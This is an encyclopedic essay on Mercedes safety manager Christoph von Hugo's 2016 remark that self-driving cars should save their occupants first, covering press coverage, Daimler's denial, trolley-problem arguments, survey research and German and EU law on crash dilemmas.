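# Christoph von Hugo's 2016 remark that self-driving Mercedes cars would save their occupants first

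## What von Hugo said in Paris and how Daimler replied

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, spoke to the press at the Paris Motor Show about self-driving cars, including what such a car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. Published reports quoted his advice for a case where you are sure of saving "at least one person": "Save the one in the car." News outlets on three continents reported this as a plan by Mercedes to program its cars to protect their occupants and let pedestrians die. Later that month Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, replied that the press had misquoted him, that it had made no such decision, and that neither programmers nor machines may weigh human lives.

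### Automation levels and the trolley problem

Engineers grade self-driving technology on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. Level 1 includes cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front (Fortune, 2021). At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a human must supervise. At Level 3 the car drives and may ask the human to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human within set conditions, such as a particular kind of road, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. At the time, Mercedes was selling a Level 2 E-Class that could accelerate, brake, steer and change lanes, according to *Mercedes says self-driving cars will save occupants at all costs*, an article from the British motoring outlet Driving. So von Hugo was talking about cars that nobody could yet buy. The ethical question applies to the upper levels because no human is waiting to take the wheel, so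 the car's software determines what it does in the last second.

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about whether one may cause one person's death to prevent the deaths of others. Naumov and Yew (2019), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, trace it to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined a runaway tram whose driver can either do nothing and let five people die or turn on to another track, where one person will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others later built variants, many to test whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die. In the motoring version, one of the possible victims is inside the vehicle. *Car and Driver*, the American magazine at the centre of the dispute, described children running into the road in front of a car that cannot stop, with a speeding truck on one side and a cliff on the other. Daimler calls a case like this a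 "dilemma situation", meaning a crash in which every available manoeuvre seriously harms someone.

### The man and the interview

Von Hugo's full title was Manager of Driver Assistance Systems, Active Safety and Ratings. In Top Gear's *Q&A* (2016) from the same show, published on 3 October, he talked mostly about reliability. A driver-assistance system only has to help on the rare occasions when the driver is inattentive, but a self-driving car has to cope every time, and he thought even 98 per cent reliability was too low. He gave the example that if power steering fails today, the driver's hands are already on the wheel and can supply the extra force. Once the carmaker has told people to let go of the wheel, a fault in one case out of 10,000 is no longer acceptable.

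When Top Gear asked whether a fully self-driving car was plausible by the end of the decade, von Hugo promised a "highly autonomous" one and ruled out a Mercedes without a steering wheel. This seems to be a polite no to Level 5. Carmakers later missed many such dates, and by 2021 Fortune was describing more than five years of promises and delays. Von Hugo stayed in the same line of work. In *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system*, Baldwin (2026) describes riding through San Francisco with him in a car that Mercedes still declined to call autonomous.

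The Australian site motoring.com.au published von Hugo's remark on 5 October 2016. In *Save the driver, says Benz*, Taylor (2016) reported that future Level 4 Mercedes cars "will be programmed to save the people they carry". He wrote that the company had "unequivocally" settled the choice between its passengers and an errant pedestrian, "or 10 pedestrians". *Car and Driver* followed on 7 October with a report that applied the claim to both Level 4 and Level 5 cars. Michael Taylor wrote that report too, as NPR (2016) noted when it repeated his paragraph a few days later. The British magazine *Auto Express* also had the interview, and The Register's *Mercedes answers autonomous car moral dilemma* and Bailiwick Express both quoted from its version.

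The three versions differ only slightly, but the differences are informative. The *Car and Driver* wording below comes from the excerpts in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* and, for the middle row, from Brown's *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*.

| Passage | motoring.com.au | *Car and Driver* | *Auto Express* |
|---|---|---|---|
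| What one knows for sure | "that one thing, one death, can be prevented" | "that one death can be prevented" | "that one thing, one death, can be prevented" |
| Crashing the car to spare others | "You could sacrifice the car, but then" | "You could sacrifice the car. You could, but then" | "You could sacrifice the car, but then" |
| Crashes that automation cannot prevent either | left out | "automated vehicles can't prevent, either" | "with automated vehicles we can't prevent either" |

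*Auto Express* and motoring.com.au both quote von Hugo's stumble, "one thing, one death", at the same point, and he is very unlikely to have repeated it to two reporters on separate occasions. *Auto Express* also has a clause that motoring.com.au lacks, so it can't simply have copied the Australian article. Most likely, all three articles came from one recording or set of notes of a single conversation, and a different editor tidied each.

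This affects how strong the agreement is as evidence. If Taylor alone interviewed von Hugo and his material went to three publications, they count as one source, and a mistake in his notes would appear in all of them. If several reporters interviewed von Hugo together, the agreement is real corroboration. The Register credited the interview to *Auto Express*, which fits a shared session but equally fits a magazine buying a freelancer's copy.

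Von Hugo's quoted remark is narrower than Taylor's paraphrase of it. He said to save the person in the car if you know you can save one person, and if all you know for sure is that one death can be prevented. His reason was that nobody can say what happens to the people outside once the car has swerved. In the remark itself, he does not mention pedestrians, levels of automation or programming. The ten pedestrians and the statement that all future Level 4 and Level 5 cars "will prioritize" the people they carry come from Taylor's paraphrase.

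The paraphrase might still be a fair guess at what the advice would mean in practice. A car usually has more information about its own seats than about the pavement, so a rule of saving whoever can most surely be saved would tend to favour the people inside. Von Hugo himself went from not knowing what would happen to the people outside to "so you save the ones you know you can save", and he named the person in the car. No published quotation includes a statement from him that Mercedes had decided to program its cars this way.

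### Why people were angry

A second round of outlets still printed the conditional quotations, but their headlines dropped the condition. The Register announced on 12 October that Mercedes would "just run over pedestrians" and added underneath that they were probably "peasants anyway". Its writer also took "you could sacrifice the car" to mean that von Hugo valued a car above a human being, although the sentence is plainly about crashing the car with people in it. Driving described him as protecting the customer "at all costs", but that phrase was Driving's own. Morris (2016) was more careful in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, published in Fortune on 15 October. He wrote that the cars would not neglect bystanders and that he found the reasoning fairly compelling, though few readers will have gathered that from the headline.

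Much of the anger was about money. In *Mercedes Decides Who An Autonomous Car Should Save*, Jalopnik joked that an S-Class would gladly run over a child, then an orphan, then a group of sick orphans, to spare the "caviar-guzzling millionaire" inside. Its follow-up explained that because most people do not own a Mercedes and most who do are rich, an occupant-first rule (one that gives the occupants' safety more weight than that of people outside the car) sounds like the rich buying the right to run over everyone else. The same remark from a maker of cheap hatchbacks would probably have caused less anger.

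The Register also pointed out that the people being saved are often the ones who brought the fast-moving car into the situation. road.cc, a cycling site, expected criticism from cycling groups, vulnerable road users (those without a vehicle body to protect them) and the wider public.

One Jalopnik reader, quoted by Stevens in *Future safety*, defended von Hugo's position as "the correct answer" and did not want his own property deciding whether he lived or died, "not for orphans, not for priests". The psychologist Joshua Greene had predicted this dilemma in *Science* earlier that year, in a passage that Bailiwick Express reprinted. He wrote that critics would blame the maker of an occupant-first car for devaluing other people's lives, and the maker of a car that minimises total deaths for being willing to kill its own passengers. Jalopnik concluded that a carmaker's only safe course was to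 avoid the question.

### Daimler's statement

In one early response, a Mercedes spokesman told Driving that the ethics of such situations needed thorough discussion and that for now the company was concentrating on preventing them. He did not dispute the quotation. In another, David McCarthy of Mercedes-Benz said of the car, "We're not going to program it to make a choice", in the Australian radio item *Can self-driving cars making ethical decisions* on 3AW.

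Daimler's headquarters in Stuttgart issued the formal denial, most probably on 18 October 2016. Motor Authority says only that Mercedes issued it "on Tuesday", which could be the 11th or the 18th, since *Car and Driver*'s report appeared on Friday 7 October. The Register on the 12th, NPR on the 13th and Morris on the 15th all ran the story without a denial, and Morris added one on Thursday the 20th. Jalopnik, reporting the denial as fresh news, placed the uproar in the previous week, which also fits the 18th. Stevens, who had read the denial, dated the original reports to "this week", which fits the 11th better, but The Register, NPR and Morris would then all have missed the denial.

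Jalopnik printed Daimler's statement in full, as seven points. The first was a no-weighing rule, under which neither programmers nor the software itself have the right "to weigh the value of human lives". Second, Daimler said its engineers were working to avoid dilemma situations completely, for example through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy". Third, in direct answer to the headlines, it said that it had in no instance decided in favour of occupants and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. Fourth, it said that deciding for one person and thus against another is not legally permissible in Germany and that other countries have similar laws, a claim that needs checking separately.

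The fifth and sixth points are in slight tension with the first. Daimler called for a broad international debate to settle the legal and ethical issues in the long term, and promised to build whatever the law required and society found acceptable. If nobody may ever weigh lives, that debate has not much left to settle. Perhaps the company meant that carmakers should not make the choice but legislatures might. In the seventh point, Daimler complained about the press: "A statement by Daimler on this topic has been quoted incorrectly."

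Daimler did not say in any of the seven points what a car would do if a dilemma situation arose anyway, a gap that Motor Authority noticed at once. Motor Authority summarised the fourth point as a ban on harming someone else to protect an occupant, but under Daimler's wording the car may not sacrifice the occupant for a pedestrian either.

### Whether the press misquoted him

Daimler's complaint changed from one outlet to the next. It told Jalopnik that von Hugo had been misquoted and that some of his words "were omitted". It told Bailiwick Express that the quotes had been taken "out of context". In a German agency report carried by Autohub, Daimler objected that a statement had been misrepresented. These accusations differ, because a reporter can leave out a sentence or put an accurate quote in a misleading context without getting any of the printed words wrong.

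Daimler never published the missing words. It was right that some were missing, since the table above shows each editor trimming something, but none of the known cuts changes the meaning. A missing sentence like "of course this isn't what our cars will do" would have changed it, but nobody at Daimler claimed that von Hugo had said one. Jalopnik asked *Car and Driver* about the error and learned that nobody had yet notified the magazine of one. It promised to update its story if a full transcript turned up, and the story has no such update. No recording has surfaced either. Taylor's original article is still online with the quotations intact and no correction.

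The company also had strong reasons to deny the remark whether or not von Hugo had made it. The headlines were dreadful, and according to Autohub, a German federal ethics commission under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio had started work on automated driving in late September. A carmaker that seemed to have settled the question by itself would have looked presumptuous. Because the company would have denied the remark in either case, its denial is weak evidence about what he said. The near-identical quotations, the lack of any corrected wording and the spokesman who let the quote stand make it likely that von Hugo said what Taylor printed, or something very close to it.

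Daimler's other claim, that an occupant-first rule was not company policy, is more credible. Jalopnik reported the company as saying that the manager's words did not reflect its official stance, which is an odd thing to add if he never said them. Daimler can speak with authority about its own policy, and it had taken a similar position in public before Paris. At a Daimler symposium on the law and ethics of autonomous driving, covered by Automotive Fleet, the management board member Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt had called the safety of every road user the top priority. Her statement is probably too general to bind an engineer writing crash software, but nothing in the published record shows Mercedes adopting an occupant-first rule. An engineering manager thinking aloud at a motor show could have said everything attributed to him without such a rule existing.

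### The remark as a policy

The denial spread less widely than the remark. On 21 October, a day after Morris's update, the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems (2016) wrote on its blog that the company was "taking a stance", in a post titled *Self-driving Mercedes will be programmed to sacrifice pedestrians to save its passenger(s)*. *Controllable Planning, Responsibility, and Information in Automatic Driving Technology* (2019) describes the episode as something Mercedes itself "said in public".

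The logicians Naumov and Yew went furthest and turned the quotation into a formal rule. Each manoeuvre is scored by how many people inside the car it is guaranteed to kill, beyond the unavoidable minimum, and the car may choose only manoeuvres that score zero. Such a car will never pull into the path of a bus if that is certain to kill its passengers. It may still pull into a lane where another car might or might not hit it, because no passenger's death is guaranteed there. Von Hugo had not said whether the rule applied to each Mercedes separately or to several acting together, so Naumov and Yew had to decide. Applied to a group, the rule could have one Mercedes sacrifice its passenger to save two in another. In a footnote they say that Mercedes "later retracted this policy", although Daimler's position was that it had never had such a policy.

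As late as 2025, Milford, Malgir and colleagues wrote in *All things equal* that Mercedes "has announced" it would design its cars to put occupants first. They cite Taylor's article in *Car and Driver* and Morris's in *Fortune*. The *Fortune* article has had Daimler's denial at the bottom since 20 October 2016.

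## The case for saving the occupants first

Mercedes probably never adopted an occupant-first rule, but a carmaker could have respectable reasons to adopt one. Von Hugo's own reason was that you should save the person you are sure you can save. Others have defended the rule by arguing that buyers would refuse a car without it, or that a carmaker owes special care to the people in its cars.

### Saving whoever is sure to live

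Von Hugo's reasoning has some basis in engineering. A carmaker's engineers have crashed copies of the car into barriers and measured what happened to the dummies, but they can't test every swerve. The pedestrian may jump the same way as the car, or the car may slide onto a pavement where other people are standing. Because the car is sure to save its occupants but might not save the pedestrian, putting the occupants first looks like the better bet.

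An invented example shows when this argument holds. A car with one occupant can't stop before it reaches *n* pedestrians. If it stays on course, the occupant certainly lives and all the pedestrians die. If it swerves, the occupant certainly dies and each pedestrian survives with probability *p*. Staying saves one life and swerving saves *np* lives on average, so staying saves more only if *np* is below 1. With one pedestrian, staying saves more unless the swerve is certain to work, but with three, swerving saves more once *p* exceeds one third.

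Von Hugo's phrase "at least one" could mean that he cared about guaranteeing a survivor and not about the average number saved. A guarantee is worth something, but it can mean giving up too many lives. Suppose there are 100 people in the road, and swerving has a 99 per cent chance of saving them all and a 1 per cent chance of saving no one. Only staying on course guarantees a survivor, but hardly anyone would choose it, because it saves 98 fewer people on average.

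The example also assumes that swerving is certain to kill the occupant. If it kills the occupant only with probability *q*, swerving saves *np* + (1 − *q*) lives on average and staying saves 1, so swerving saves more whenever *np* is greater than *q*. With one pedestrian, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, swerving saves 1.7 lives on average. This calculation applies the equal-weight rule, which minimises total expected harm and counts each person the same, inside or outside the car.

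Crash statistics give a rough idea of which version is more realistic. *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* (2010), David Richards's report for the UK Department for Transport, estimates how often British crashes killed pedestrians and belted drivers at different speeds. The Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, reprints his central estimates in its review *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025).

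| Speed | Pedestrian hit by the front of a car | Belted driver, frontal impact | Belted driver, side impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 7% | 3% | 25% |
| 40 mph | 31% | 17% | 85% |

The pedestrian column uses the car's speed when it hits the pedestrian, while the driver column uses the change in the car's own speed during the crash. That change is close to 40 mph if the car runs into a lorry at 40 mph, but only about 20 mph if it runs into an identical stationary car. Hitting a pedestrian hardly slows a car, so the occupant risks very little by staying on course.

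At these speeds, neither the pedestrian nor the occupant is certain to die. The test is still whether *np* exceeds *q*, but *p* now means the drop in each pedestrian's risk of death, which can't be more than 0.31 at 40 mph. Suppose the car can avoid one pedestrian by swerving nose first into something solid at 40 mph. If the swerve is sure to miss the pedestrian, *np* is 0.31 and *q* is 0.17, so swerving is better. If it has only an even chance of missing, *np* falls to 0.155 and swerving is slightly worse. So von Hugo was right that uncertainty about the people outside can change the answer, even when nobody's death is certain.

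How the car hits the obstacle matters even more. If the car is hit on its side at 40 mph, swerving is the better choice only if there are at least three pedestrians in the road. A swerve may also hit someone who was not previously in danger, and a careful programmer would add that risk to *q*. The first version of the example becomes realistic at motorway speeds, because Richards put the driver's risk in a frontal impact at 60 per cent at 50 mph and 92 per cent at 60 mph.

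These figures are rough, because Richards had only 118 drivers in side impacts and 197 pedestrians, and the crashes date from 2009 or earlier. Other data mostly make swerving look better. The AAA Foundation's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* gives American pedestrians a 50 per cent risk of death at 42 mph, well above the British risk at 40 mph. Using German crashes, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson's *Safe speeds* (2022) puts a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 10 per cent when the closing speed is 29 km/h. A car driver reaches that risk at a closing speed of 112 km/h, equivalent to two cars meeting head-on at 56 km/h each.

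A more basic problem with the certainty argument is that it favours whoever the car is most certain to save, who isn't always the occupant. Suppose a car can certainly spare a pedestrian by braking hard, but a van is so close behind that it might not stop in time. The argument then favours the pedestrian, so someone who wants the car to protect its occupant in this case too needs a different argument.

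### What buyers would accept

In *Autonomous Cars Don’t Have a ‘Trolley Problem’ Problem*, published on 19 October, the motoring writer Alex Roy (2016) argued that Mercedes can only survive by protecting its passengers above everyone else, because nobody will get into an S-Class that might sacrifice them. He predicted that any brand whose self-driving cars put others first would fail. Roy knew that Daimler had disowned von Hugo's remark and thought von Hugo had been brave to make it.

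Roy also made a less selfish argument for the rule. Some experts expected self-driving cars to eliminate 90 per cent of crashes if everyone used them. He thought people would switch only if the cars protected them in every scenario, and that a rule that looks callous in a single crash would therefore save lives overall.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year and that self-driving cars cause a tenth as many per mile. If self-driving cars that give every life equal weight make up 30 per cent of traffic, deaths fall to 7,300. If occupant-first cars make up 40 per cent, deaths fall to 6,400, of which the self-driving cars cause 400. The occupant-first rule would have to cause another 900 deaths, more than tripling the toll from self-driving cars, to cancel this benefit. The benefit depends on the rule attracting more buyers, so there is none if both kinds of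 car sell equally well.

Roy could have cited research from earlier that year in which most respondents sided with von Hugo when the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, describes six online surveys of 1,928 Americans, conducted between June and November 2015 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, approval was only 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

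The answers changed when Bonnefon and colleagues asked about buying. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative to save more people. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. Programming that kills the car's own passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for a car to buy.

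Regulation is the usual remedy for this kind of free-riding, but the respondents didn't want that either. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if the law required it to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that such a law might delay adoption so much that it caused more deaths than it prevented.

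Later surveys found less support for the idea that buyers want a car that puts them first. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan to choose a setting for a driverless car. Only 23 per cent of the British and 16 per cent of the Japanese picked a car that always saves its occupants. The most popular choice was saving the most lives in Britain (46 per cent) and saving pedestrians in Japan (57 per cent). Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to buy a driverless car if every one on sale followed the same rule.

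| Rule in every driverless car | Britain, mean | Japan, mean |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Save the pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

Saving the occupants ties with saving the most lives in Britain and comes last in Japan. If Roy were right, the occupants' row would be well above the others. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to choose between cars at different prices, the average British respondent treated a switch from saving the most lives to saving the occupants like a price rise of about £3,170. The average Japanese respondent treated it like a rise of about £6,470.

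Takaguchi and colleagues argue that letting each owner choose the setting would sell the most cars. That may be true, but the top row of the table is weak evidence for it, because people answered that question before reading anything about whom the car might kill. Some of the drop afterwards could come just from thinking about fatal crashes.

*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) found that 41.5 per cent of 460 people in China would buy an "egoist" car that protects its owner and 44.1 per cent a utilitarian one. But 77.4 per cent would buy a "hybrid", which puts the owner before pedestrians and then saves as many pedestrians as it can. In a choice between owner and pedestrians, the hybrid does exactly what the egoist car does. Its popularity suggests that many people will accept an occupant-first rule if it is described more kindly, although Sui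 always showed the hybrid last, which may have made it more popular. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a survey of 580 Chinese participants who would pay more for a car that saves its occupants. There is some demand for such cars, then, but it varies greatly with the country and the wording.

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), Mayer, Bell and Buchner asked Germans to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. People in the passenger and pedestrian roles tended to favour their own survival. But in an online panel of 365 people, even most of those imagining themselves as passengers accepted their own death if it would save two or more pedestrians.

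Participants may have answered in a way that made them look good. To check, Mayer and colleagues asked another 1,380 people to imagine being a lone pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. Some answered directly. The others gave a single answer that combined this question with one about their month of birth, so that nobody could work out an individual's opinion. About 41 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second wanted the car to sacrifice the five passengers. Because the results were so similar, people seem to have answered honestly, although this test covered pedestrians and not people shopping for a car.

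None of these respondents spent real money on a car. Most of the questions described deaths as certain, and Bonnefon and colleagues admit that real software will have to deal with odds. They ask whether a car may avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall because its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. The surveys also asked people to consider a rule that a car buyer might never hear of. The adoption argument depends on the number of lost sales, which can't be calculated from a one-point drop on a seven-point scale.

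Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan suggest in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* that telling nervous buyers about the total risk might change their minds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that switching to a self-driving car cuts a person's yearly chance of dying in a car from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that an equal-weight rule raises it to 1.1. The buyer is still about nine times safer than before. Shariff and colleagues also think carmakers could market the car as a sign that its owner cares about others, much as Toyota Prius owners enjoyed being seen to care about the environment.

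Governments could also take the choice away from buyers. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that under plausible conditions driving an ordinary car would become comparable to driving drunk, and a ban on selling new ordinary cars would be justified. They rely partly on the case for compulsory vaccination. Under such a ban, carmakers would no longer need an occupant-first rule to persuade people to buy self-driving cars. Roy's argument is about the transition to self-driving cars, and it gets weaker as they replace ordinary ones.

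Driverless taxis weaken this argument further. The surveys by Bonnefon, Takaguchi and Sui all asked about buying a car, but a taxi passenger chooses a single ride, probably on price and waiting time. The operator chooses the vehicle, and it may have to compensate injured pedestrians as well as injured passengers. Riders could still quickly leave a company after a notorious crash, since switching apps is much easier than switching cars. But they would be reacting to a death in the news, which could as easily be a pedestrian's as a passenger's.

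### Loyalty to the people inside

A carmaker might owe its occupants something extra even if buyers didn't care whom the car saved first. Most people accept that some relationships justify partiality, so that a parent may save her own child before a stranger's and a doctor may put her own patients first. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose her.

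The occupant of a Level 4 car has given up the wheel and the brake because the maker said it was safe, so she can't do anything to save herself. That makes her more like a patient under anaesthetic than an ordinary customer, and she could fairly call it a betrayal if the car then drove her into a wall by design. This argument applies to a robotaxi passenger as much as to an owner, and it doesn't depend on sales or on who is easiest to predict.

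The weakness of the argument from loyalty is that people mostly accept partiality in deciding whom to help. A doctor may treat her own patient first, but she may not take a kidney from a passer-by to do it. A car that hits a pedestrian does the harm itself. A defender can answer that driving into a wall to avoid the pedestrian also kills someone, and that a car braking in its lane isn't steering at anybody. That is a fair defence of staying on course, but an occupant-first rule could also make the car swerve into a pedestrian to escape an oncoming lorry, which looks much more like taking the kidney.

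It also isn't clear that the occupants' feelings can justify the maker's choice to favour them. We would probably forgive a father who swerved towards a stranger to save his daughter, but mostly because he had no time to think. Shariff and colleagues point out that a manufacturer has plenty of time. One expert interviewed by Milford and colleagues thought that cars should act selfishly because human drivers are selfish by nature. Natural selfishness explains what drivers do, but it doesn't show that a company is entitled to plan the same behaviour.

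Family loyalty can favour pedestrians as well as the people in the car. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to imagine a young relative who often rode in the car, the share choosing to save the occupants rose to 57 per cent in Britain and 40 per cent in Japan. When the relative was often a pedestrian instead, 50 per cent of the British and 74 per cent of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians.

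Loyalty might still justify giving occupants some extra weight. In the earlier arithmetic, the car would then swerve only when *np* is greater than *wq*, where *w* is the weight of the occupant's life relative to a pedestrian's. An equal-weight rule sets *w* at 1, and the policy in the headlines made it practically infinite. With Richards's figures for a frontal crash at 40 mph and a swerve sure to miss the one pedestrian, the car swerves if *w* is 1.5 and stays on course if *w* is 2. The comparison with parents and doctors may show that *w* can be more than 1, but a programmer can't use it to choose between 1.5 and 2.

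## The case against ranking occupants first

Critics of von Hugo's remark had two different objections, which few people separated at the time. One was Daimler's own rule against weighing one life against another. The other was that people who bring a dangerous machine onto the road have no right to pass its danger on to bystanders. Both objections rule out swerving into a pedestrian to save the passenger. But if the pedestrian is straight ahead and the car can avoid him only by hitting a wall, the second objection requires the car to hit the wall and the first forbids it.

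### What German law forbade in 2016

The no-weighing rule goes back to a case about hijacked planes. A clause in Germany's Aviation Security Act let the state shoot down an airliner if terrorists were flying it at a city. The Federal Constitutional Court struck out the clause on 15 February 2006. It held that shooting down the passengers would violate human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects, even if they had only minutes to live and far more people would die on the ground. In 2017, Udo Di Fabio's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving summarised the reasoning by saying that the state would be treating innocent people as a "mere instrument" for saving others.

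The judgment alone settles little about cars, because it concerned a government ordering the deaths of known people, whereas a carmaker is a private company whose programmers don't know who will be on the road. Daimler's claim that favouring one person over another is illegal rests more on ordinary criminal law. Under section 34 of the German criminal code, someone may harm another person's interests to avert a danger only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. German lawyers give every life the same value and don't add lives together, so killing an innocent person to save others never passes this test.

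Two criminal lawyers, Jan Joerden and Frank Peter Schuster, argued about what this meant for self-driving cars in Eric Hilgendorf's *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017), a collection of papers from conferences in 2015 and 2016. Joerden started with a railwayman who can save 100 people on a train by switching it to a track where it will kill five workmen. German law requires him to leave the switch alone. If he pulls it, a court will probably excuse him because of the extreme pressure he was under, but he will still have acted unlawfully. A passer-by with a rifle could even lawfully shoot him to protect the workmen.

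Joerden pointed out that this result needs two premises, that lives can't be weighed against each other and that killing by an act is worse than letting people die. He applied both to a self-driving car that can't stop for a vehicle with five people in it and could avoid it only by swerving onto a pavement where a child is playing. Under those premises, the car has to carry on and kill the five. A human driver who swerved under pressure might be excused, but a programmer isn't under that pressure, and an excuse wouldn't make his program lawful anyway. Joerden also rejected letting the software choose at random, which he compared to a car that picks at random between driving through town at 50 km/h and at 100 km/h.

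At the end of his paper, Joerden considered a case almost identical to von Hugo's. A car is heading for an obstacle that will kill its passenger, and it can save him only by driving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian. Joerden concluded that swerving would be unlawful here too. So on the mainstream view, Daimler was right that German law forbade this, the most notorious thing an occupant-first car might do.

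Daimler's claim covered every decision for one person and against another, but on Joerden's account the law itself makes such decisions all the time, usually against whoever is already in the way. Suppose pedestrians are in the road and the car can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. Joerden only asked whether the car would have to drive its owner to his death to save five people. His premises imply that it would not be allowed to, because steering off the cliff is an act and staying on the road counts as an omission. German law as Joerden read it would therefore protect the occupant in the case *Car and Driver* described, where the children are in the road.

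Daimler's remark that other countries have similar laws is also doubtful. Joerden thought that most English and American criminal lawyers would let the railwayman choose if five people were on each track.

### The manufacturers' answer

Schuster openly took the side of the car industry, and he attacked Joerden's second premise. A driver who keeps the wheel still may be letting something happen, but a programmer who writes "brake without steering" instructs the car just as much as one who writes "brake and turn left". In a bend, it isn't even clear what going straight would mean. The programmer therefore faces several prohibitions on killing and can't obey all of them. Schuster compared him to someone in the crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, who is pushed forward until he must step on one fallen person or another. The law can't reasonably condemn him whichever way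 he steps.

The programmer, unlike the man in the crowd, could decline to act. Joerden thought that he must decline if he can't write the software without programming an unlawful killing. Schuster answered that this would achieve nothing, since about 3,000 people would still die on German roads every year. Schuster seems to have the stronger argument. Even if a carmaker declines to write a rule for dilemma situations, the car it sells will still respond to them in some way, and its engineers can usually work out how.

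Schuster's argument doesn't fully justify an occupant-first rule. He wrote that manufacturers would always want to give occupants some preference, for the same commercial reason that Roy gave. But he defended crash software legally by arguing that a program creates no unlawful danger if it lowers everyone's risk of becoming a victim. A preference for occupants lowers their risk by raising someone else's, so it fails his test unless the extra sales save enough pedestrians to offset that increase.

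### Rules 8 and 9

The Ethics Commission published twenty rules in June 2017. Its members included Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Hilgendorf, who chaired its working group on unavoidable harm. According to rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Rule 9 forbids distinctions by personal features such as age or gender, and forbids carmakers "to offset victims against one another". The next sentence seems to weaken this rule: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

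The commission tried to reconcile these sentences by comparing crash software with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Software that minimises the number of victims could be acceptable for the same reason, provided it reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure". Joerden had already attacked this comparison when two philosophers proposed it in 2015. He argued that nobody programs a vaccine to kill a particular person under conditions fixed in advance, and that a man who plants a time bomb can't defend himself by saying he didn't know who would walk past.

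After making the comparison, the commission still refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. It thought a car might reasonably minimise deaths when several people are already in imminent danger, but its members couldn't agree on this and recommended more research. So even this commission, which Daimler helped to staff, had no rule against weighing lives that covered every case.

### What the 2021 act left open

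Germany's act on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021. Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt, writing in the car-law journal RAW (2021), explain that the act is meant for Level 4 vehicles in areas approved by the authorities, and that a private owner could hardly meet its obligations. It therefore applies mainly to shuttles and commercial fleets.

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act contains the rule on dilemma situations. Its wording comes from the German federal government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. The car needs an accident-avoidance system that gives human life "the highest priority" over other interests, such as property. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may make "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

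Sitting in the car probably doesn't count as a personal characteristic. The Ethics Commission's examples were age, gender and physical or mental constitution, which stay with a person, whereas a passenger stops being an occupant as soon as he gets out. On this reading, section 1e stops a car from protecting a young pedestrian over an old one, but not from protecting its passenger over either of them. The rule also doesn't mention how many people are in danger, so it doesn't clearly forbid counting them.

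The drafters also left out rule 9's ban on sacrificing people who are not involved. Elsewhere in section 1e, though, the German government required the car to refuse a manoeuvre from its remote human supervisor if it would endanger road users or "uninvolved" people. A court might still fill the gap with the constitution, since any rule on dilemma situations must respect human dignity, according to the official reasons for the bill. But in 2021 the act itself did not settle whether manufacturers could favour their passengers.

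The European Union gave a much clearer answer a year later in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation repeats the ban on weighting by personal characteristics and adds that the protection of people outside the vehicle may not rank below the protection of people inside it. That rules out an occupant-first rule for vehicles approved under the regulation, but a car that always put pedestrians first would comply with this requirement.

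UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, is vaguer and doesn't rank occupants against other road users. It requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk to both groups, and to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The difference matters for Mercedes because Drive Pilot, the automated system it has sold to private buyers, is Level 3 and built to UN rules, while von Hugo was talking about more automated cars.

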